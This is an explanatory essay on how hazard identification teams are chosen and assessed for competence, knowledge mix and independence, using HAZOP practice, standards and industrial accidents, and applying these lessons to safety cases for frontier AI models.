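# Competence, team composition and independence in hazard identification for AI

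## What a hazard identification team does and why its makeup counts as evidence

Hazard identification is the organised search for a system's hazards, which engineers carry out before they estimate how likely or how severe an accident would be. In the process industries, on the railways and in defence, a small team usually goes through a design in a series of meetings and lists what could go wrong. The risk estimates, alarms and operating rules that follow are based on that list, so they cover a hazard the team missed only by luck. Developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art, now face the same problem. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and a safety case needs a list of hazards.

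A hazard is a condition or source of potential harm, whereas risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A corroding pipe full of hot oil is a hazard even if it never bursts. Definitions vary, however. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, an international guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), keeps roughly this meaning of "hazard" in its current edition (2016) but redefines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses a method in which a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The difference matters little when choosing a team, provided that its members agree on one meaning before they start.

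A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Safety case writers typically take the known hazards one at a time and argue that the developer has removed or controlled each. This does little to show that the system is safe if the list omits an important hazard, so the writers also need a completeness claim, which states that hazard identification has missed no hazard that matters.

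### Two rows of a HAZOP worksheet

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team technique that the Mond Division of the chemical company ICI developed in 1963, according to Ladkin (2005) in *Ontological Analysis*. The team divides the design into parts and agrees on the design intent of each part, or what it is meant to do. It then applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "as well as" and "reverse", to each feature of the part. Each time, the members ask whether the part could depart from its intent in that way, what would cause it and what would follow.

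BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the guide's first edition, which the 2016 edition has replaced, gives a worked example. Two pumps carry materials A and B from separate tanks into a reactor, where they combine. The reactor may explode unless it always contains more A than B. The team studies the line that brings A from its tank, including the pump. The design intent of this part is to move A continuously and faster than B arrives. The leader applies the guide word "no" to "transfer", which gives the deviation that no A moves. Possible causes are a stopped pump or a blocked line, and the consequence is an explosion, since B keeps arriving. The design shows no safeguard, so the team proposes a flow meter on the line for A, with an alarm and an automatic trip that stops pump B. One member takes responsibility for the action.

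Much of this is mechanical, since anyone can combine "no" with "transfer". But getting from a stopped pump to an explosion requires knowing that the reaction is dangerous when A runs short. In this example, the drawing includes a note about that danger, so an attentive reader could make the connection without knowing any chemistry.

Six rows further down, the team has no such help. The guide word "as well as" prompts it to consider whether something else happens in the pipe while A moves through it, such as corrosion, crystallisation or decomposition. The row lists no cause, consequence or safeguard. It has only the initials of the member who has to look into it and a remark that the team would need more specific details. The team may identify a hazard here if that member knows how A behaves in a steel pipe, or knows whom to ask. Otherwise it will close the row without recording one.

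Something very similar happened at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. On 6 August 2012 a pipe there failed, and a cloud of hydrocarbon vapour engulfed 19 employees, all of whom escaped. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to the *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). The cause was sulfidation corrosion, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil thin the pipe wall. Chevron's hazard analysis team had examined the pipe under the deviation "leak/rupture" but had not named corrosion as a possible cause, according to the CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013). Chevron already knew of the danger, because in 2006 a group that included a corrosion engineer, a metallurgist and an inspector had identified the line as at risk. But the hazard analysis teams did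 not typically ask corrosion experts for help, and the CSB concluded that they identified mechanisms such as corrosion only when a participant happened to know of them.

The fire can't be blamed on the list alone. In the ten years before the accident, employees who understood the corrosion recommended more inspection or better steel at least six times, and management did not carry out those recommendations on the section that failed. We can't know whether one more entry in a hazard analysis would have persuaded the same managers to act. The CSB's finding is clear, however, about why corrosion was missing from the analysis.

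### Why nobody can check completeness by reading the list

A worksheet does not show which hazards the team missed. If the corrosion row in the worksheet for material A is closed with no action against it, a reader cannot tell whether the team considered corrosion and rightly dismissed it or whether nobody present knew anything about it. Ladkin calls this the completeness question: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? In his view, analysts cannot answer it with HAZOP or with failure mode and effects analysis, in which they start from the failure of single components and work forwards to the consequences.

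BSI acknowledges that there is no guarantee a study will identify every hazard, and that a HAZOP team considers only the parts that appear in the design description. A team can record every combination of guide word and feature it considered, including those that revealed no hazard, so that an auditor can confirm none were skipped. But the auditor cannot tell from the record whether the team's answers are right, or whether it chose the right guide words and features.

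In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2016) argues that analysts can still achieve completeness relative to a chosen vocabulary. They list all the objects in a system with their properties and relations, count as functional hazards whatever they can express in that vocabulary, and show that they have covered every one. He reports that his group does this successfully, and he tells analysts to then ask which phenomena lie outside the vocabulary. As an illustration, he describes how the computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to show that an example in a book by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson did not give a complete hazard analysis. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that Jackson had not identified either.

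So somebody still has to choose the vocabulary, and can only put into it what he or she knows about. The author of a safety case is left to argue for completeness indirectly, from how the list came about. Made explicit, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These people examined this system by this method.
2. Between them they had the competence, the mix of knowledge and the independence that the task required.
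3. Teams of that kind, using that method on a system of this kind, rarely miss a hazard that matters.
4. Therefore the list probably misses no hazard that matters.

The conclusion is only probable, but safety arguments are mostly inductive, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out, and nobody can prove their claims with certainty. Premise 3 is the hardest to support. A developer can document the first two premises with minutes, qualifications and contracts, but premise 3 is a claim about how much such teams actually find, which certificates cannot establish. How to weigh such claims is therefore a subject in its own right.

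Hazard identification may need a systematic method, but that does not make the method sufficient. Mylius comes close to ranking the method above the people when he argues that without a systematic one it is impossible to be highly certain of having missed no significant risk. He may well be right that it is needed, but the Richmond team had guide words, a list of deviations, and the right deviation for the right pipe in front of it, and these were not enough. BSI's whole document describes a systematic method, and it too says that success depends greatly on the ability and experience of the leader and on the knowledge, experience and interaction of the members.

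### Three roles and three properties

The facilitator, whom BSI calls the study leader, plans the study, agrees who will be on the team, proposes the guide words and runs the meetings. BSI says this person should be trained and experienced in leading such studies and should not be closely associated with the project or its designers.

Domain experts each bring knowledge of one subject. In a HAZOP they include the designer, who explains how the system would respond to a deviation, and a user, who explains what the deviation would mean in operation. Other specialists may attend only the sessions that need them. BSI recommends the smallest team that covers the necessary skills, generally at least four people and rarely more than seven, because larger teams work more slowly.

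The independent safety assessor is not part of the hazard identification team. According to the ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), the assessor judges, separately from anyone who designs, develops or operates the system, whether its safety requirements are adequate and whether it meets them. The assessor does not draw up the hazard list but has to decide whether to rely on it. European railway law has a similar role, the assessment body, described in the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA)'s *Assessment body*. This body must be "independent and competent" but may be internal or external, so independence comes in degrees and does not always require a different employer.

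The competence of a team's members, their mix of knowledge and their independence all affect whether a hazard gets onto the list. Competence is an individual's demonstrated ability to do a stated task to a stated standard, and many employers have formal schemes for assessing it. The mix is judged across the whole team, by whether the members' combined knowledge covers the system's hazards. Independence is freedom from ties of management, money or prior work that could bias a judgement.

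A study can have any two of these and still fail because it lacks the third. Suppose, in the earlier row about corrosion in the pipe for material A, that A does attack the steel. The study could fail in three ways, and the finished worksheet could look the same each time. In the first, an outside firm supplies a team with all the right specialisms, but its materials engineer lacks competence, having never dealt with anything like A, and wrongly assures the others that the pipe will last. In the second, everyone is outstanding and comes from outside, but the team has the wrong mix. They are all process and control engineers, and corrosion never comes up. In the third, the materials engineer knows what A does to steel but is not independent. The engineer reports to a project manager who has promised a start-up date, and lets the row pass.

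Real accidents are seldom so clear-cut. Richmond is a fair example of a poor mix, since the company had corrosion experts but its teams did not usually consult them. The chemical works at Flixborough in England, where an explosion killed 28 people in 1974, is an example of missing competence. That March, six managers and engineers had met to decide what to do about a cracked reactor, the fifth in a chain of six, and agreed to remove it and bridge the gap with a pipe. The meeting was not a formal hazard study, but the engineer for the area attended throughout and the deputy works engineer attended part of it. Even so, nobody seems to have regarded the connection as more than routine plumbing, according to the Court of Inquiry's *The Flixborough Disaster*. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated whether the flexible bellows at either end of the pipe could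 take the sideways forces on them, or consulted the manufacturer's guide, which clearly warned against such an arrangement without proper support.

The Court of Inquiry believed that a properly qualified works engineer with enough authority would have refused to restart the plant before finding the cause of the crack, and that the extra time would have revealed at least some of the problems with the pipe. It also held that the wish to resume production had led those present to overlook the danger. Flixborough therefore illustrates a lack of competence but doesn't isolate its effect from that of the wish to resume production.

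Boeing employees with the relevant expertise, in posts created to serve the regulator, knew of a serious hazard in the 737 MAX, but apparently none of them reported it to the regulator. The aircraft had a software function called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to this, although federal guidelines assume four, and described the condition as "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing nevertheless placed the failure in the less severe category "major", partly because it had determined that pilots could react within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration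 (FAA), knew of the test. The committee saw an inherent conflict of interest in this arrangement. It found no evidence that any of the four had told the FAA about the result (quoted in AirInsight). It also acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to disclose the result (quoted in Business Jet Traveler), so the four may not have broken any rule.

### What is different about a trained model

BSI requires an accurate and complete description of the design before the study begins. The developer of a frontier model can describe its architecture and training, but no designer chose the billions of learned numbers that produce its behaviour, and no drawing shows what each is meant to do. Designers of a plant should also list in advance every reasonable use and misuse they expect, but people discover many uses of a general-purpose model only after its release.

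The hazards of AI span largely unrelated fields. Feakins and colleagues build one example safety case around both help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. A HAZOP leader can have someone search databases for accidents with similar technology, but there are few past incidents of the catastrophic harms that most concern frontier developers.

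All this leaves more to the team's judgement, and in 2025 the developers' published procedures did little to structure that judgement. Mylius found that their safety frameworks mentioned workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method of hazard identification. He proposes using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts map the commands and feedback that pass between people, software and models, then ask how each command could become unsafe. He demonstrates it on an AI agent that might leak a company's code, starting with 18 hazards that he assumes an earlier threat-modelling exercise has supplied.

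## Specifying and assessing competence

To support the claim that competent people drew up a hazard list, a developer has to decide what those people must be able to do, and then check that they can do it. Degrees, certificates and years in the industry are evidence of that ability, but they vary in strength. Laws and international standards require competence but contain little about how to establish it. Most of the detail comes from British guidance and consultants.

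### What the rules require

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, requires companies that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to carry out a process hazard analysis. This is the American term for identifying hazards in a chemical plant and making a first evaluation of the results. HAZOP is one of the methods OSHA accepts. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires a team with expertise in engineering and process operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience and knowledge of the particular process, and one member must know the method. A team that meets the same conditions must update the analysis at least every five years.

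These sentences set no level of expertise and mention no evidence that an employer should collect. An employer could comply at a refinery like Chevron's in Richmond without putting a corrosion engineer on the team. Oregon OSHA, the state regulator, sets more specific conditions for its lead inspector under this rule than the rule sets for the people whose analysis is inspected. The lead inspector must have taken at least one specialised course, such as one on hazard analysis in the chemical industries, and have relevant experience, for example in investigating refinery fires.

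IEC 61508 is the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, such as the automatic trip that stops pump B in the earlier HAZOP example. According to Process Engineering's *Briefing*, the first edition required competence only for functional safety assessment, but the second, published in 2010, requires it of everyone who carries out a defined safety activity. Employers must match competence to each person's specific duties, consider how much supervision the person needs, and keep reassessing. But the consultant Mirek Generowicz (2013) points out in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment* that the standard does not specify how to define or assess competence. The second edition of IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, goes a little further by requiring periodic assessment of individuals and a written procedure for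 managing competence. The consultancy Primatech takes these requirements to cover hazard analysts whose work supports functional safety. Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists "more detailed requirements on competence of people" among its changes.

Two British documents supply much of what the standards leave out. The Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, wrote *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), known as the "Red Book", with the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and the British Computer Society (BCS). It contains fifteen principles for running a competence management system, the procedures by which an employer specifies, assesses, develops and monitors staff competence. Following it is voluntary, but an employer who does will normally be doing enough to comply with the law in Great Britain.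 The Red Book does not list competences, but employers can find them in the "Blue Book", which the same three bodies published in 1999 and revised in 2007. It divides work on safety-related systems into twelve units, including hazard and risk analysis and independent safety assessment.

### From a description of the system to a list of names

The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) begins with a description of the system. The buyer of an assessment describes how novel, complex and critical the system is, what technology it uses, how far it depends on software, how the developer builds it and where it will operate. The required competences follow from this description. A hazard identification team can be specified in the same way, but it has to be chosen before the hazards have been analysed. In *Core topic 1*, its guide for inspectors,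 the Health and Safety Executive wants sites to link competence to their analysis of major-accident hazards. A company can do that for its operators and maintenance staff, but when it chooses the hazard identification team, it can only ask for specialists in dangers that somebody already suspects. In the HAZOP example, anybody would ask for a chemist who knows how A and B react, but a materials engineer would be on the list only if someone had thought of corrosion, so the list of competences has to stay open while the study runs.

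For each role, the employer next lists the work activities and the technical skills, behaviour and knowledge that each requires. The Red Book recommends wording that allows clear-cut assessment. For example, "can state which grades of steel this chemical attacks, and at what temperatures" is a better criterion than "understands corrosion", which hardly any engineer could fail.

The employer then sets a level for each competence. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Process Safety Competency* (2018), guidance from a body that the process industry funds, uses four levels, from awareness to mastery, and recommends one for each topic in each of 24 roles. An integrity engineer, whose field includes corrosion, should have the highest level in asset integrity but only the second in hazard identification and risk assessment. A process safety adviser should have the third level in hazard identification and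 the second in asset integrity. A hazard study of a pipe therefore needs both people, because the engineer may be only moderately good at searching for hazards and the adviser may know only the basics of how pipes fail.

The next step is to gather evidence of each person's competence. Ross and Armstrong, in *Process Safety Competence Assurance*, describe a scheme in which candidates first respond to statements about what they know and have done. The scheme does not ask them to rate themselves, which its designers think makes the answers more honest. A subject expert then interviews each candidate to check the answers. At Generowicz's firm, an assessor reviews each claim against rules of evidence. Among other things, the evidence must be relevant to the technology, reasonably recent and verifiably the candidate's own work.

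After assessing each person, the employer checks the team against the full list of competences. No member has to cover everything, since the ISA Working Group and the Red Book both apply the requirement to the team as a whole. However, members' levels of competence in a subject cannot be added together, so three people who have each attended a lecture on corrosion cannot replace a corrosion engineer.

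Each person's record should state which criteria they met and in what setting, any restrictions such as a need for supervision, plans for further training, the assessor's name and the assessment's expiry date. An employer can close a competence gap by training someone, supervising them or bringing in another specialist. If a gap remains when a hazard study starts, the safety case should also mention it, so that readers know where the hazard list is likely to be incomplete.

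Assessments also go out of date. The Science and Technology Facilities Council, a British research body, sets an interval of at most five years for some of its safety training (STFC, *SC40*). The Health and Safety Executive warns that skilled people can lose sight of their limitations again as technology changes or they slip into bad habits, and it recommends reconsidering competence whenever someone's responsibilities or working context change. UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, cites a regulator's research report on major accidents in which companies had gradually lost knowledge of their own processes. The companies had not noticed because they did not review competence regularly, particularly during and after reorganisations. Five years would be far too long for someone who assesses frontier models, which can change substantially within months.

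### The IET framework for assessors

The ISA Working Group, a joint group of the IET, the BCS and two other professional bodies, has a competence framework for independent safety assessors. Much of it also applies to the people who draw up hazard lists. The framework divides competence into three types.

Technical competence includes methods such as HAZOP and risk assessment, the principles of safety management, auditing, and the ability to present findings. For some techniques, an assessor needs only to understand them, not to be able to carry them out. Knowledge covers the technology and its domain, the relevant laws and standards, and related disciplines such as software and human factors. Behavioural competence includes the ability to reach a judgement, get information out of people, resist inappropriate influence and recognise threats to one's independence.

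The framework notes that buyers do not usually specify behaviour when they hire an assessor. This is understandable, since a requirement such as "resists pressure" is hard to write into a contract and harder to verify from a CV. As a result, a buyer may check an assessor's other qualifications but not whether he or she will report an unwelcome finding. The working group does expect the assessor's own organisation to include behaviour in its requirements.

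The framework refers to the Blue Book's three levels of competence. A supervised practitioner knows enough about good practice to work on the tasks while a more senior person checks the results, and need not have worked on a safety-related project before. A practitioner has enough demonstrated experience to work without detailed supervision and keeps up with developments. An expert understands why people do things in certain ways, knows how systems have failed in the past, and is "able to work in novel situations".

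That last ability matters most where there is little past practice to follow, and it is the hardest to document. Generowicz reproduces the Blue Book's criteria for one task, defining the scope of a safety-related project. A supervised practitioner must be able to describe the information the task requires and how to obtain it. Practitioners and experts share a single criterion. They must show from design documents, minutes and similar papers how information was collected on past projects. For this task, at least, the same papers would support either grade, and none need come from a novel situation.

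The ISA Working Group considers training a useful indicator of competence but not sufficient on its own. It also wants buyers to specify and assess competence more rigorously where a failure would have worse consequences, or where the design, the design procedures or the application are "novel or untried". The advice about novelty is sound but hard to follow, because a candidate's past projects are least informative when the system is unlike anything that came before. A buyer who follows it has to rely less on past work and more on seeing how candidates handle an unfamiliar problem.

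### Baybutt's scheme for hazard analysis teams

In *Competence of PHA Teams*, Paul Baybutt (2014) considers OSHA's conditions for process hazard analysis (PHA) teams minimal and proposes a formal programme of selection, assessment, documentation, monitoring and reassessment. Each type of participant has technical criteria, such as knowledge of the method, and personal criteria, such as impartiality. The company classes each criterion as critical or recommended. It also considers how the members will work together, since capable people can still form a dysfunctional team. Baybutt wants outside bodies to certify team leaders, who facilitate the analysis.

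Baybutt reports that companies often treat people as competent to lead a study merely because they have read a book about it, taken a short course, or sat in on a study as a member or note-taker. He prefers written or oral tests, demonstrations, and observation of the person at work. Personality tests may help in choosing leaders, but he fears they would discourage technical staff from taking part.

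His scheme is unusual in that it also tries to measure whether the team performs. The obvious measure would be the number of accidents that the team failed to foresee, but Baybutt rejects it. Catastrophic accidents are too rare to provide enough data, they are often far more complicated than any scenario in an analysis, and no analysis is likely to identify every scenario anyway. He suggests four substitutes:

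- the average time the team takes to identify a hazard scenario
- the number of scenarios it identifies, relative to the size and complexity of the process
- the number and type of its departures from the guidelines for the study
- the number and type of findings when auditors examine its work

Comparing these figures with the competence assessments is meant to test whether the selection criteria pick out people who do better studies. This is a good idea, and few schemes attempt anything like it, but the measures are weak. A team could do well on the first two by quickly listing dozens of trivial scenarios, and counting departures from guidelines only measures how closely the team followed them. An audit could reveal a missed hazard only if the auditor knows of it. The figures can therefore help identify a careless team, but they can't be used to work out what share of the hazards a careful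 team found.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CV and project records | Which systems the person has worked on, in what role and how recently | How much of the work was the person's own, and how good it was |
| Certificate | Knowledge of concepts, standards and calculations on the day of the examination | Whether the knowledge lasted, and whether the person can apply it |
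| Interview | Whether the person can explain past decisions and reason about a new case | How the person behaves in a tiring meeting with colleagues who disagree |
| Observed performance | What the person does with a real design and a real team | What the person missed, unless the observer already knows the hazards |

According to Generowicz, a functional safety examination can test whether candidates understand layers of protection or can calculate a probability of failure. It cannot practicably test whether they can work in a team, judge how far to trust failure data, or draw out from others what a system must do, and these abilities are close to what a HAZOP requires. He describes one popular certificate, TÜV Rheinland's FS Engineer, for which candidates typically take a three-day course and sit the examination on the fourth day. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns that an examination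 directly after training may measure only short-term retention. The certificate also requires three years of experience in functional safety, so it is better evidence of competence than the examination alone. HSE still advises employers to use any certificate to reduce the work of their own assessment, not to replace it.

Project records in hazard identification may not show what each person contributed. A HAZOP worksheet is the work of a team, and a candidate who attended forty sessions may have contributed to every row or to none. An interviewer can ask which hazards the candidate raised and check the answer with former colleagues. Direct observation is better, and it works best on a case whose hazards the assessor already knows. Performance tests for AI experts are based on this principle.

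This evidence comes from a particular setting, and competence may not carry over to another. According to the Red Book, the ability to wire equipment from a diagram transfers almost completely. At the other extreme, someone competent to write engine management software for a car may not know how a computer-controlled suspension fails, and until they do, they are not fully competent to write software for it, even though both systems are in the same industry. In another example, an assessor considers a fictional John Smith for software work on emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants. Smith has designed control sequences well for a car plant, and the assessor records him as an experienced designer with no specific expertise in shutdown systems.

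Smith's programming skill probably does transfer, but he lacks knowledge of how shutdown systems go wrong, which a hazard identification team needs. Skill in running or taking part in a study moves between industries much more easily than knowledge of the hazards does. A developer who recruits an experienced HAZOP engineer to study a language model gains that skill but still needs people who know the hazards, whose competences a separate matrix would set out.

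### How the procedure fails

A company can follow every step and still end up with the wrong people, for example by writing the requirements to fit whoever is free. Baybutt notes that the pool of candidates is often small and that a plant may have only one possible process engineer. If that engineer falls short, a careful company keeps the requirement, records the shortfall and arranges help. If the company instead lowers the requirement until the engineer meets it, the file shows no gap. An outside reader can't easily tell this from a genuine match, but it helps to know when the company set its criteria, because criteria fixed before anyone proposed names can't have been tailored to those names. The Red Book also recommends testing criteria through a pilot study, benchmarking or independent review.

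Another failure occurs when the buyer cannot judge the answers. Under the ISA Working Group's procedure, the buyer selects requirements from a table of competences, and the candidate uses the same table as guidance in replying. A weak candidate can repeat the buyer's wording and add the name of a project. The working group therefore insists that buyers be competent to assess the replies, and advises them to use a safety adviser if necessary. But a buyer who knows too little to choose an assessor may also be unable to choose an adviser. Machine-learning engineers who need a virologist have this problem from the start. They can ask other virologists, preferably several with no stake in the appointment, or set the candidates a problem with a known answer.

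Employers may also assess only the technical staff. Generowicz argues that the underlying problems in major accidents tend to be managerial or organisational, while functional safety courses train almost only technologists. The Red Book extends competence management to directors and to managers whose main contribution is financial or commercial. Richmond shows the need for this, because managers there did not act on their specialists' advice.

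The 61508 Association, a British industry group, acknowledges in its *Competence Guidelines* that many people find competence management systems daunting, and that they found the very detailed code of practice the IET published in 2015 daunting too. The IET followed it with a simpler framework in 2022. The association advises companies just to start and to improve the system as they go. That is reasonable for a company with nothing in place, though an incomplete system supports only a modest claim in a safety case.

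There is little evidence that any of these schemes leads teams to find more hazards. The research report that UKOPA cites found shortcomings in competence in every major accident it covered, but showing how much they mattered would require a comparison with plants that had no accident. Generowicz, whose firm has used the Blue Book since 2004, reports that it works well in practice but gives no figures for hazards found or missed.

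## Choosing the facilitator and running the sessions

The team members supply the knowledge, but the facilitator decides how to divide the system, which prompts the team considers, how long it spends on each and what goes into the minutes. A bad decision on any of these can keep a hazard off the list even when a team member knows about it. Companies therefore use different criteria to choose facilitators than to choose the other members.

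### The study leader in IEC 61882

Under IEC 61882:2016, the current HAZOP guide, a trained and experienced study leader has to ensure comprehensive coverage of the system by logical, analytical thinking. The guide does not specify how much training or experience is enough. The leader should preferably have a recorder, and the sessions should take place in a frank and open atmosphere.

Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) lists what changed from the 2001 edition. The leader now "facilitates" the study instead of conducting it. Primatech thinks this is a better description because leaders do not necessarily identify hazards themselves. Before the sessions, the leader helps the manager who commissioned the study check that the members have the right competences, and generally chooses the combinations of guide words and properties.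 The leader is ultimately responsible for keeping the sessions short enough, and far enough apart, for people to stay alert. Afterwards, the leader and a representative of management sign the final report. The new edition omits the earlier norm of four to seven members and the section on auditing studies. Primatech argues that companies should still audit their studies, as regulators in various jurisdictions require.

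Primatech lists no change to the condition that the leader should not be closely associated with the project. The Petro Solutions' *Defining Roles and Responsibilities of the HAZOP Team* says the leader should be independent of the design team "as far as possible", which allows a small company to appoint somebody fairly close to the design. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) explains that the separation matters because design engineers tend to defend their design, and project managers their budget. He wants the leader to be independent of the project but not necessarily of the company.

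The IEC describes its publications as recommendations and does not certify that anyone has followed them. A developer who cites IEC 61882 in a safety case therefore still has to say who led the study and how the company knew that this person was competent to lead it.

Some companies reserve trained facilitators for more dangerous work. Hydro Tasmania (2026), an Australian electricity company, requires one for complex systems, changes to automatic safety systems and sites where several contractors work at once. For minor design changes, a member of the project team with no formal training may lead the study. This saves effort, but someone has to decide that a change is minor before anyone has studied its hazards. A small change can be dangerous, and the modification that led to the Flixborough explosion was a single pipe. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of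 Offshore Installations*, saw little evidence that the size of a modification, in time, cost or staff, corresponds to the size of the threat it can pose.

### Training and testing leaders

New Zealand has a national unit standard for the role, worth ten credits at level 6 of its qualifications framework. Under NZQA's *Lead a Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) study in the workplace*, candidates must explain how common equipment fails, prepare and lead a study, and give three situations where a HAZOP is suitable and three where it is not. One criterion covers "non-ideal situations", such as dominant and quiet personalities, a defensive design engineer, fatigue and insufficient time.

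However, candidates mostly have to meet their own organisation's requirements, so a pass can mean different things at different employers. The unit has no criterion on independence from the project. Assessors must have an engineering qualification, membership of a professional engineering body, or a science degree with practical engineering experience. This condition does not require them to have led a HAZOP.

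Bridges (2018), in *Building Competency in Internal PHA/HAZOP Leaders*, holds that only expert leaders can judge another leader, and that they have to watch the candidate at work. He runs a firm that trains leaders, and he recommends the following route to companies. Candidates for small studies, which cover a single change to a plant, need at least four years' experience, including two in operations or production engineering. After some introductory courses, they take a two-day leadership course, and an expert coaches the best of them through four to eight real studies. They then lead six more on their own, after which the expert reviews all the work and decides whether to certify them. For major studies, candidates need at least seven years' experience and a five-day course, followed by one to three weeks of coached meetings and another two or three weeks without a coach.

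One of his examples suggests why examinations are not enough. Nineteen people took a five-day leadership course in December 2014, and all of them scored between 86 and 100 in the examination. The instructors rated one person who scored 100 only "okay as team member". They saw strong potential as a leader in just two people, one of whom had scored 88. A week in a classroom is also weak evidence of leadership ability, which is a good reason for the coached studies that follow.

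For companies that hire a leader from outside, Bridges suggests an interview, a short test on a moderately complex scenario, and observation during the first week of the study. He believes at least 90% of the leaders and scribes available for hire fall short of his standard. He sells training to fix this, so the figure deserves some caution, but the vetting he proposes is cheap.

Braben (2022), in *Facilitator Competence for Human Reliability Assessments*, proposes a similar test for leaders of related workshops, in which operators discuss mistakes they could make themselves. The assessor watches the candidate at work and then asks about situations that did not arise. There are no percentage scores, and a candidate who does not meet every element is "not yet competent", so an excellent grasp of the method cannot make up for an inability to get people talking.

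### How the facilitator affects the list

Several experienced leaders have described how studies go wrong. Signs of many of these failures appear in the minutes, but a reader can rarely be sure what caused them.

The team can miss a hazard because of how the leader divides up the system. In the earlier example of two pumps feeding a reactor, the danger is an explosion if A stops while B keeps arriving. If the leader treats both lines as one part, whose intent is to feed the reactor, the guide word "no" gives the deviation "no feed", which is harmless. The team might still find the explosion through another guide word, such as "part of". Rushton and colleagues consider this redundancy a strength of HAZOP, but add that it can make the meetings tedious. BSI says the parts should be small in a complex or dangerous system. One warning sign in the minutes is a part whose design intent covers several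 functions. Another is a consequence that stops at the edge of a part, such as "high flow to the next vessel", when no later row follows it up.

If the leader leaves a property off the list of prompts, the omission affects every session. Primatech therefore wants teams to be free to add to the list, and warns that American regulators may cite companies that don't allow this. Under the 2016 guide, the team also considers matters such as access and the working environment when it finishes each part, and the report includes the guide words and properties used. If these match those from a study of a different plant, and the team added nothing, the leader probably copied them without much thought about the new system.

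The leader also has to control the pace. Feltoe regards a team that stops responding as the first symptom of tiredness. He would start at eight and finish at three, with a break every hour after a first session of an hour and a half, and he would schedule a five-day study across a weekend. Lihou, in *Hazard & Operability Studies*, expects a team to get through about three drawings of a simple plant in a day, but only one or two of a complex one. In practice, managers often tell the leader how much time is available. Feltoe says the two most common problems are too little time and holding a HAZOP before anyone has properly reviewed the design. When time is short, he wants the leader to study the most important parts properly and record that the team has not done the rest. If the team rushes instead, its entries may get shorter through the day, or there may be a run of "no credible cause" just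 before the end. Readers can only notice this if the minutes show which session each row comes from.

Some members say little unless the leader asks them, so Lihou puts easy, direct questions to them, for example by asking one to summarise an agreed action for the secretary. Feltoe suggests giving a dominant member the job of taking the minutes. Lihou also warns that if leaders start listing causes themselves to save time, everyone else sits back and lets them dictate. The Western Australian regulator, the Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, considers rank important too. Its guidance, *Human factors in the HAZOP process*, recommends a facilitator members feel comfortable speaking up in front of.

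Minutes seldom name the speaker, but a reader can compare them with the attendance list. If a corrosion engineer attended for three days and no row mentions corrosion, either there was no corrosion hazard to find or the leader never drew the engineer out. Recording who raised each hazard would help settle this, but might also make people more guarded. As Feltoe points out, specialists who are only on call can only answer questions that somebody else has raised, so they could not have helped a team like the one at Richmond unless a member had already thought of corrosion.

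Teams may also agree too soon because they want harmony or defer to an expert. The Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety recommends inviting dissent and setting aside time at the start of the next session for ideas people have had since the last one. A defensive design engineer may answer every deviation with reasons why it cannot happen. Feltoe asks such engineers to assume that the safeguards have failed, and to assess the safeguards only after the team has identified the hazard. *The Leading Edge*, published by the risk consultancy Risktec, likewise advises the leader to guide the team to the worst consequence without safeguards, so that a possible major accident isn't left out of the record because an alarm should prevent it. Risktec also describes a hypothetical operator who tells the team that running 300 metres in full protective equipment at 48°C to operate a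 valve in an emergency is routine. If the leader doesn't question this, perhaps nobody will. Premature agreement tends to appear in the minutes as "not credible" with no reason given, or as a safeguard with no evidence that it works. A long study with no recorded disagreement is also suspicious.

A reader can see few of these signs if the minutes include only the rows that led to an action. Feltoe wants the minutes to include every hazard the team identified, with its safeguards. Feltoe also wants a scribe who understands the discussion and can slow it down. Safety Solutions' *HAZOP Introduction checklist* (2019) has the leader project the minutes onto the wall and makes every member responsible for objecting to anything wrong in them. Rushton and colleagues note that full minutes don't guarantee a good study. Without them, though, it is very hard for anyone else to check the study.

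### Evidence on facilitation

Most of this advice comes from people who lead studies or teach others to lead them. Much of it is plausible, but there is little evidence about how many more hazards a team finds by following it.

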